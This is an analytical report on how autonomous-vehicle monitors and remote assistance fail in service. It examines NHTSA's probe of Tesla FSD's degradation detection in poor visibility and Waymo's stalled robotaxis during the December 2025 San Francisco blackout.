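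An overall crash rate can hide the effect of unfamiliar conditions. Waymo's 271.3 million miles include about 182 crashes with an injury, or 0.67 per million miles. If one mile in a thousand involved a particular problem, such as a displaced camera, and the crash rate on those miles were 20 times higher, the problem would add only three or four crashes to the total. Chance alone typically moves the total by about 13. If Waymo published those 271,300 miles separately, the problem would be obvious, because there would be about four crashes instead of the normal 0.2.

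Human help also hides a policy's weaknesses. If two fleets have the same crash rate, but one asks for help every 20 miles and the other every 10,000, the first fleet's policy is much less able to cope alone. A car that can't cope can also avoid crashing by stopping in the road, as many Waymo cars did during a blackout in San Francisco, but it then obstructs other road users.

The breakdown by city is the closest thing to evidence on distribution shift in the published crash rates. Waymo's injury crash rate was 0.81 per million miles in Atlanta, where it has driven least, compared with 0.52 to 0.86 in its other areas. That suggests its system transfers reasonably well to a new city, although the Atlanta rate is based on only about seven crashes. A move to a new city is also planned, so the company can map the streets and test beforehand, unlike when a camera slips out of position without warning.

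A sudden change would show up in help requests much sooner than in crashes. Waymo now drives roughly 4 million miles a week, which at its usual rate produces two or three injury crashes. If a change doubled that rate, the company might see five in a week, but about one ordinary week in eight has at least that many. Suppose its cars normally ask for help once every 1,000 miles, or 4,000 times a week. A 10 per cent rise would add 400 requests, far more than the 60 or so by which chance would typically change the weekly total if requests were independent.

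To infer robustness from fleet records, outsiders would need at least these figures:

- Mileage and crashes for each condition, such as heavy rain, roadworks or the first weeks after a software update, with human crash rates for the same conditions.
- Help requests per thousand miles, with the cause of each and what the car did while it waited.
- The hours and places in which the company withdrew its cars, and why.
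- Sensor and actuator faults found in the workshop, with the distance each car had driven since the fault began.

Engineers could also use the workshop figures to test the monitors. When a mechanic finds a camera out of position, engineers can search the car's logs for the day the camera moved and check whether an alarm followed. A few hundred such repairs would show how often the monitor misses a displaced camera in ordinary service, including displacements that experimenters hadn't thought to simulate.

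## Investigations of failures on the road

Without such workshop records, the most detailed evidence on how monitors fail in service comes from official inquiries into particular incidents. One recent inquiry concerns a series of Tesla crashes in which drivers got little or no warning that the cameras no longer had a clear view. Another concerns a power cut in San Francisco, during which Waymo's cars requested human help in uncertain situations but sent too many requests at once.

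### Tesla's cameras in glare, fog and dust

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is a Level 2 system despite its name, so the driver must supervise it throughout. According to Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026), Tesla dropped the forward radar that its cars had used alongside cameras in May 2021, reportedly after engineers had warned that rain or sun could blind the cameras and cause crashes. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, told the site's editor that ordinary radar added more noise than information. He conceded that cameras with high-resolution radar would be better than cameras alone, but said that no such radar existed then, which the editor disputes.

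Musk's argument has some merit, because software that receives conflicting readings has to choose which sensor to rely on, and a false radar echo could make a car brake unnecessarily. But the conflict can also be a useful warning. If the radar detects a car 60 m ahead and the camera image shows only white haze, something is wrong with the camera's view. A car with only cameras has to detect that problem from the images themselves.

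Tesla built a monitor, which it calls a degradation detection system, and sent it to new and existing cars in a software update. The monitor is probably a trained model itself, since NHTSA has asked Tesla for the monitor's training data and classification threshold.

On 28 November 2023, a Tesla using FSD in poor visibility killed a pedestrian. Tesla reported the crash to NHTSA on 27 June 2024 and began developing an update to the monitor the next day. The timing suggests a connection, though NHTSA does not claim one.

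NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2024, covering four crashes and about 2.4 million cars. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) defined the suspected defect as a failure to "react appropriately" to poor visibility, which is a fault in how the car drives. By March 2026, NHTSA had redefined it as the monitor's failure to detect that the system was impaired and to warn the driver.

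NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the closing summary of that first stage, covers nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the monitor either did not detect the poor visibility or issued an alert only immediately before impact. Tesla's replies revealed further crashes, and in each of those FSD also lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it. Poor visibility apparently caused both the driving system and its monitor to fail.

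NHTSA describes glare, fog and airborne dust as common road conditions. Tesla's training data very likely include many foggy images, so a novelty monitor might classify fog as familiar. A failure monitor is needed instead, to check whether the cameras can still detect objects far enough ahead for the car's speed.

### Why the alert has to come early

Suppose a car travelling at 25 m/s (90 km/h) enters a dust cloud, and the distance at which its cameras can detect a stationary vehicle shrinks by 20 m every second. Braking hard, at 8 m/s², the car needs 39 m to stop. If the driver takes 2.7 seconds to take over, about the average in experiments, the detection distance shrinks by 54 m before braking begins. The alert must therefore come while the cameras can still detect a stationary vehicle 93 m ahead.

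At that point, FSD could still stop comfortably for an obstacle. Many dust clouds will thin out before the range falls to 39 m, and the driver will regard alerts in those clouds as false alarms. If engineers raise the threshold to avoid these false alarms, the warning will come later in the clouds that do not thin out.

In its letter to Tesla of 2 July 2026, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA asked how much time passed between the obstruction coming into view and its detection, between detection and the alert, and between the alert and the system switching off. It also asked how Tesla had tried to reduce false detections and needless braking since April 2023, and whether those changes had caused the monitor to miss more real cases.

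In another of the letter's 24 requests, NHTSA asks for any studies of how a 2024 change to Tesla's "FSD Degraded" alert affected drivers' ability to recognise that they had to intervene. Tesla switched the alert's colour from red to yellow and removed the chime. In the experiments on takeovers, people responded about 1.4 seconds sooner to sound or vibration than to a purely visual request. At 25 m/s, a car covers 35 m in that time. Tesla may have wanted to make a frequent alert less annoying, which could be reasonable if most of the alerts were false, but the letter does not include the company's reasons.

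### Tesla's defence and its update

Tesla says drivers must stay attentive and intervene when necessary, according to FOX 29's *NHTSA heightens investigation into Tesla's driver-assistance system* (2026). That is the driver's role at Level 2. Drivers can see fog through the windscreen, so it is fair to ask why the car needs to warn them about it.

The driver cannot see how well the cameras are working. If FSD has driven normally through twenty patches of fog, the driver has little warning that the twenty-first is too thick. Glare can also affect a camera and a person's eyes differently. According to NHTSA, drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had impaired FSD, or that they were responsible for avoiding the hazard.

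Tesla's publicity may have added to the confusion. In its letter, NHTSA listed 15 public statements and asked whether each one implies more capability than the system has. In one, Tesla wrote that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions". In another, Musk wrote that it "can operate in all conditions", in reply to a post whose video described it as struggling in fog, rain and direct sunlight. Some drivers in Volvo's test-track experiment hit an object they were looking at, which suggests that drivers' expectations of the system matter and that an earlier alert would not have prevented every crash.

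Tesla has updated its monitor. According to Tesla's analysis, the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. This is a weaker claim than that it would have prevented them, and Tesla did not expect the update to make a difference in the other six. Nine crashes are too few to give a reliable proportion. Even if they were a random sample of such crashes, the true share that the update could affect might be anywhere from about 7 to 70 per cent.

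In March 2026, NHTSA did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. Tesla had also announced a "direct photon-counting" method in April 2025, which it said eliminates the effect of glare on the cameras. NHTSA has asked for the test results. A fix for glare might not help in fog or dust, which hide the vehicle ahead rather than dazzle the camera.

NHTSA moved the case to its next stage, an engineering analysis, on 18 March 2026, and said it was concerned about the monitor both as first deployed and as later updated. The analysis covers an estimated 3,203,754 cars, and the agency planned to examine six more incidents. Sriram and Shepardson reported for Reuters that NHTSA must complete this stage before it can seek a recall.

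Tesla had until 12 August to answer the July letter, but NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of the 24 requests. These included details of each crash, the changes meant to reduce false detections, and material related to an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us". Electrek infers from the title that Tesla knew radar would catch hazards its cameras missed. Electrek may be right, but the document is not public, and its title alone is weak evidence. By early December 2026, the investigation had not led to a recall.

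### Nine crashes without a rate

Investigators cannot calculate the monitor's miss rate from the nine crashes, because they see only the failures. Nine failures would mean a miss rate of 50 per cent if FSD had encountered dangerously poor visibility 18 times, but 0.1 per cent if it had encountered it 9,000 times.

NHTSA has asked for figures that could reduce the uncertainty, including counts of the monitor's correct and wrong decisions and the fleet's monthly mileage with and without FSD. The mileage alone will not be enough, because NHTSA did not ask for it to be broken down by weather. The crash files also cannot establish whether FSD is worse in fog than an unaided driver, since people crash in fog too.

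The count of nine may also be too low. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labelling had prevented it from consistently identifying crashes with FSD engaged, and the agency believes this could have led to under-reporting. The same gap could hamper retraining, because engineers who want more examples of crashes in dust first have to find them in the records.

Much of what Tesla has told the regulator is confidential. Tesla claimed confidentiality for its account of how FSD works in poor visibility and for its analysis of an incident, arguing that disclosure would help competitors. It later claimed confidentiality for an entire reply, and NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) confirms that no public version exists. Outsiders must therefore rely on NHTSA's summaries and cannot check, for example, how Tesla arrived at its figure of three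 crashes out of nine.

Other crash records have similar gaps. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) identified three further deaths in crashes where federal records list one of Tesla's driver-assistance systems as engaged. Redactions in those records limit what the public can learn about the causes. "Engaged" can also include crashes where the driver had already taken over. In the visibility investigation, for example, a crash counts if FSD was on at any point in the 15 seconds before impact.

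### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 30 per cent of San Francisco, and many traffic signals went dark. Waymo's cars had not changed, and their cameras and steering worked normally, but they could no longer use those signals to determine when to go.

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the outage. Sometimes a car also sends a request to a remote agent to confirm that it is safe to proceed, and waits for an answer. In *Autonomously navigating the real world*, published three days after the outage, Waymo wrote that it had introduced these checks as a precaution early in its deployment and that they had worked well in smaller outages.

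Waymo (2026) gave a fuller account in a filing with the California Public Utilities Commission on 30 January:

- From noon: signals began to fail, but the cars had no notable difficulty with them for several hours.
- About 3 pm: Waymo started recalling cars to its depot because some of its own buildings had lost power.
- About 5 pm: requests for confirmation rose far above their usual level. Agents took longer to answer, and some cars stood waiting at dark junctions.
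- About 5:55 pm: Waymo suspended the service and sped up efforts to park its cars or bring them back.

The filing does not explain why requests surged five hours into the outage. Nightfall may have contributed, since the sun sets shortly before 5 pm in San Francisco in late December and an unlit signal is harder to recognise in the dark. Growing congestion could also have made it harder for a car to determine whose turn it was.

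The filing also omits the number of confirmation requests and how long agents took to answer them, although the Commission had asked how long the stoppages lasted. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* reported that a Waymo representative declined on 9 January to give the number of stalled cars, citing trade secrets. The company disclosed its count of stops three weeks later, but at a city hearing on 2 March it still declined to say how long its cars had blocked traffic.

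### 829 cars and 1,593 stops

Waymo reported that 829 of its cars spent time in the affected area between noon and 11 pm. But the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) wrote after the March hearing that over 1,500 robotaxis had stalled at dark junctions or in traffic lanes, so the two figures cannot both be counts of cars.

The larger figure is probably a count of stops. Waymo logged 1,593 stops under the Commission's definition, which covers stops of at least two minutes in which a car could not proceed without outside help. The average was 1.9 stops for each of the 829 cars. In more than 96 per cent of them, the car eventually drove on by itself, and staff or first responders retrieved the rest by hand. Four per cent of 1,593 is about 64, which fits the SFCTA's figure of at least 63 retrievals.

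Even the count of 1,593 is an imperfect measure of how much trouble the cars had at dark signals. Waymo says that it includes stops caused by other drivers, congestion and ordinary road conditions, and that it isn't always clear whether a car needed the help it received. But the count would exclude a car that waited 110 seconds at each of several junctions.

The number of stops is also a poor measure of the harm they caused. The SFCTA reports that at least three Waymo cars directly hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire. Emergency services also had trouble reaching Waymo, which took almost an hour to respond in one case.

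### When every car asks at once

The average number of agents a fleet keeps busy is the number of cars multiplied by how often each car requests help and how long each request takes to answer. Suppose 800 cars each request help once every 100 minutes, and an agent needs one minute to answer. Eight requests then arrive each minute, which keeps 8 agents busy. If a blackout makes every car request help once every 10 minutes, the same fleet needs 80 agents. Waymo later reported having about 70 agents on duty for its entire fleet.

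A company could staff its control room sensibly and still have too few agents when a power cut makes many cars ask for help at once. If each car asks at random, independently of the others, the number of requests in progress varies around a mean of 8 with a standard deviation of about 2.8. Fifteen agents would then be enough more than 99 per cent of the time, and a need for 80 would practically never arise by chance. But requests are not independent when one power cut affects every junction in a district. Records from an ordinary year would not include a surge of that size, so planners relying on them would have no reason to expect one.

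Waiting cars do not make new requests, so the queue cannot grow without limit, but it can still immobilise most of the fleet. The table shows where the queue settles if every car drives for 10 minutes between requests, ignoring random variation.

| Agents on duty | Cars driving | Cars stopped | Average length of a stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 150 | 650 | 43 minutes |
| 30 | 300 | 500 | 17 minutes |
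| 60 | 600 | 200 | 3 minutes |
| 80 | 727 | 73 | 1 minute |

With 15 agents, more than 400 cars would be standing still within ten minutes of the change. These figures are invented. Waymo's real surge was probably milder, since its cars averaged only about two long stops each over the afternoon and evening.

Growth can make a fleet more vulnerable to events that affect every car at once. A fleet ten times as large, with 8,000 cars, would normally need 80 agents. About 100 would cover random variation, a third fewer per car than in the smaller fleet, because random variations largely cancel out across many cars. But a blackout that affected all the cars would require 800 agents, eight times the number on duty, compared with about five times in the smaller fleet. Sharing agents between cities helps as long as the change affects only one of them.

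A poorly managed queue can make the delays worse. Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar, observed in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that some robotaxis in pictures of the blackout were blocking others. If five cars stand in a line and an agent answers the rear four first, those four still can't move until the front car does. Smith suspected that companies lack good systems for sorting and assigning requests when they exceed capacity.

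Smith also suggested that the power cut might have disabled the wireless network, or that the cars might have rejected the agents' advice. Waymo's account of a backlog fits a shortage of agents better, but either of the other problems could still occur in another emergency. Adding agents would not help if the network failed entirely.

These problems were foreseeable. Smith points out that in late 2024 a federal advisory committee had recommended emergency planning for automated transport. Smith and Matt Wansley had also called for plans for when remote assistants and retrieval crews are overwhelmed.

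### What Waymo changed

Waymo has since set up an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, so that staff can respond sooner. The alert is in effect a monitor for the whole fleet, since hundreds of requests within a few minutes are good evidence that something has changed across the city, while a single request at one junction is unremarkable. On the day of the blackout, almost an hour passed between the surge and the suspension of service.

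The company can also now mark a region as blacked out. Cars there receive this information and request confirmation less often. At the March hearing, the company described further changes, including more training for the staff who answer its emergency hotline and a system for handling the most urgent problems first.

Sending fewer requests would shorten the queue, but whether this is safe depends on how often an agent's answer used to change what the car did. If agents approved nearly every crossing, the checks mostly added delay, but if they stopped one car in a hundred from pulling out in front of another, removing the checks would remove that protection. Waymo has not published how often agents changed the car's decision. The region mark also covers only power cuts, so an earthquake or a failed mobile network could still cause a surge in requests.

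More agents would shorten the wait, but a quick answer can also be wrong, as it was before a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus in Austin, Texas. A car's ability to reject bad advice is of limited use in such a case, because the car requests help when its software has low confidence in its reading of the scene and so may have no good grounds for overruling the answer. The case does not show how often agents make such mistakes.

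### Does stopping in a lane count as safe?

The blackout also exposed a disagreement about what a driverless car must do when it cannot continue. Smith has argued for four years that SAE International's standard needs to set a minimum level of safety for the minimal risk condition, which the stopping place must meet.

By Smith's reasoning, a car is at Level 4 if it keeps moving safely while it waits for remote assistance or reaches a proper minimal risk condition, but arguably at Level 3 if it pauses in an active lane in a way that a human driver would not. If Waymo's remote agents serve as the "fallback-ready user" of a Level 3 system, a car has no such user while it waits in a long queue for an agent.

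The danger of a stop depends on where the car stops. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two deaths in US crashes involving Teslas that were stationary in live lanes with driver assistance engaged. Tesla redacted the reasons, so it is unclear whether the system had stopped the cars. A stationary car on a fast road gives approaching drivers little time to react. On a congested city street, the more likely harm is the kind San Francisco's ambulance and fire crews encountered.

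A strict rule against stopping in a lane would have drawbacks. If a car cannot detect whether a junction is clear, standing still may be safer than crossing it to reach a parking space, and in gridlock there may be no way to the kerb. The rule could also lead engineers to make cars proceed at lower levels of confidence. Smith's comparison with a human driver partly answers this objection, because a person would also stop at a traffic light that is out. But a person would normally move on after a few seconds, when their turn came, instead of waiting for permission.

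The definition also affects what regulators can count. At most about 63 of the 1,593 stops during the blackout would qualify for California's new immobilisation reports, because the car eventually drove on by itself in all the others.
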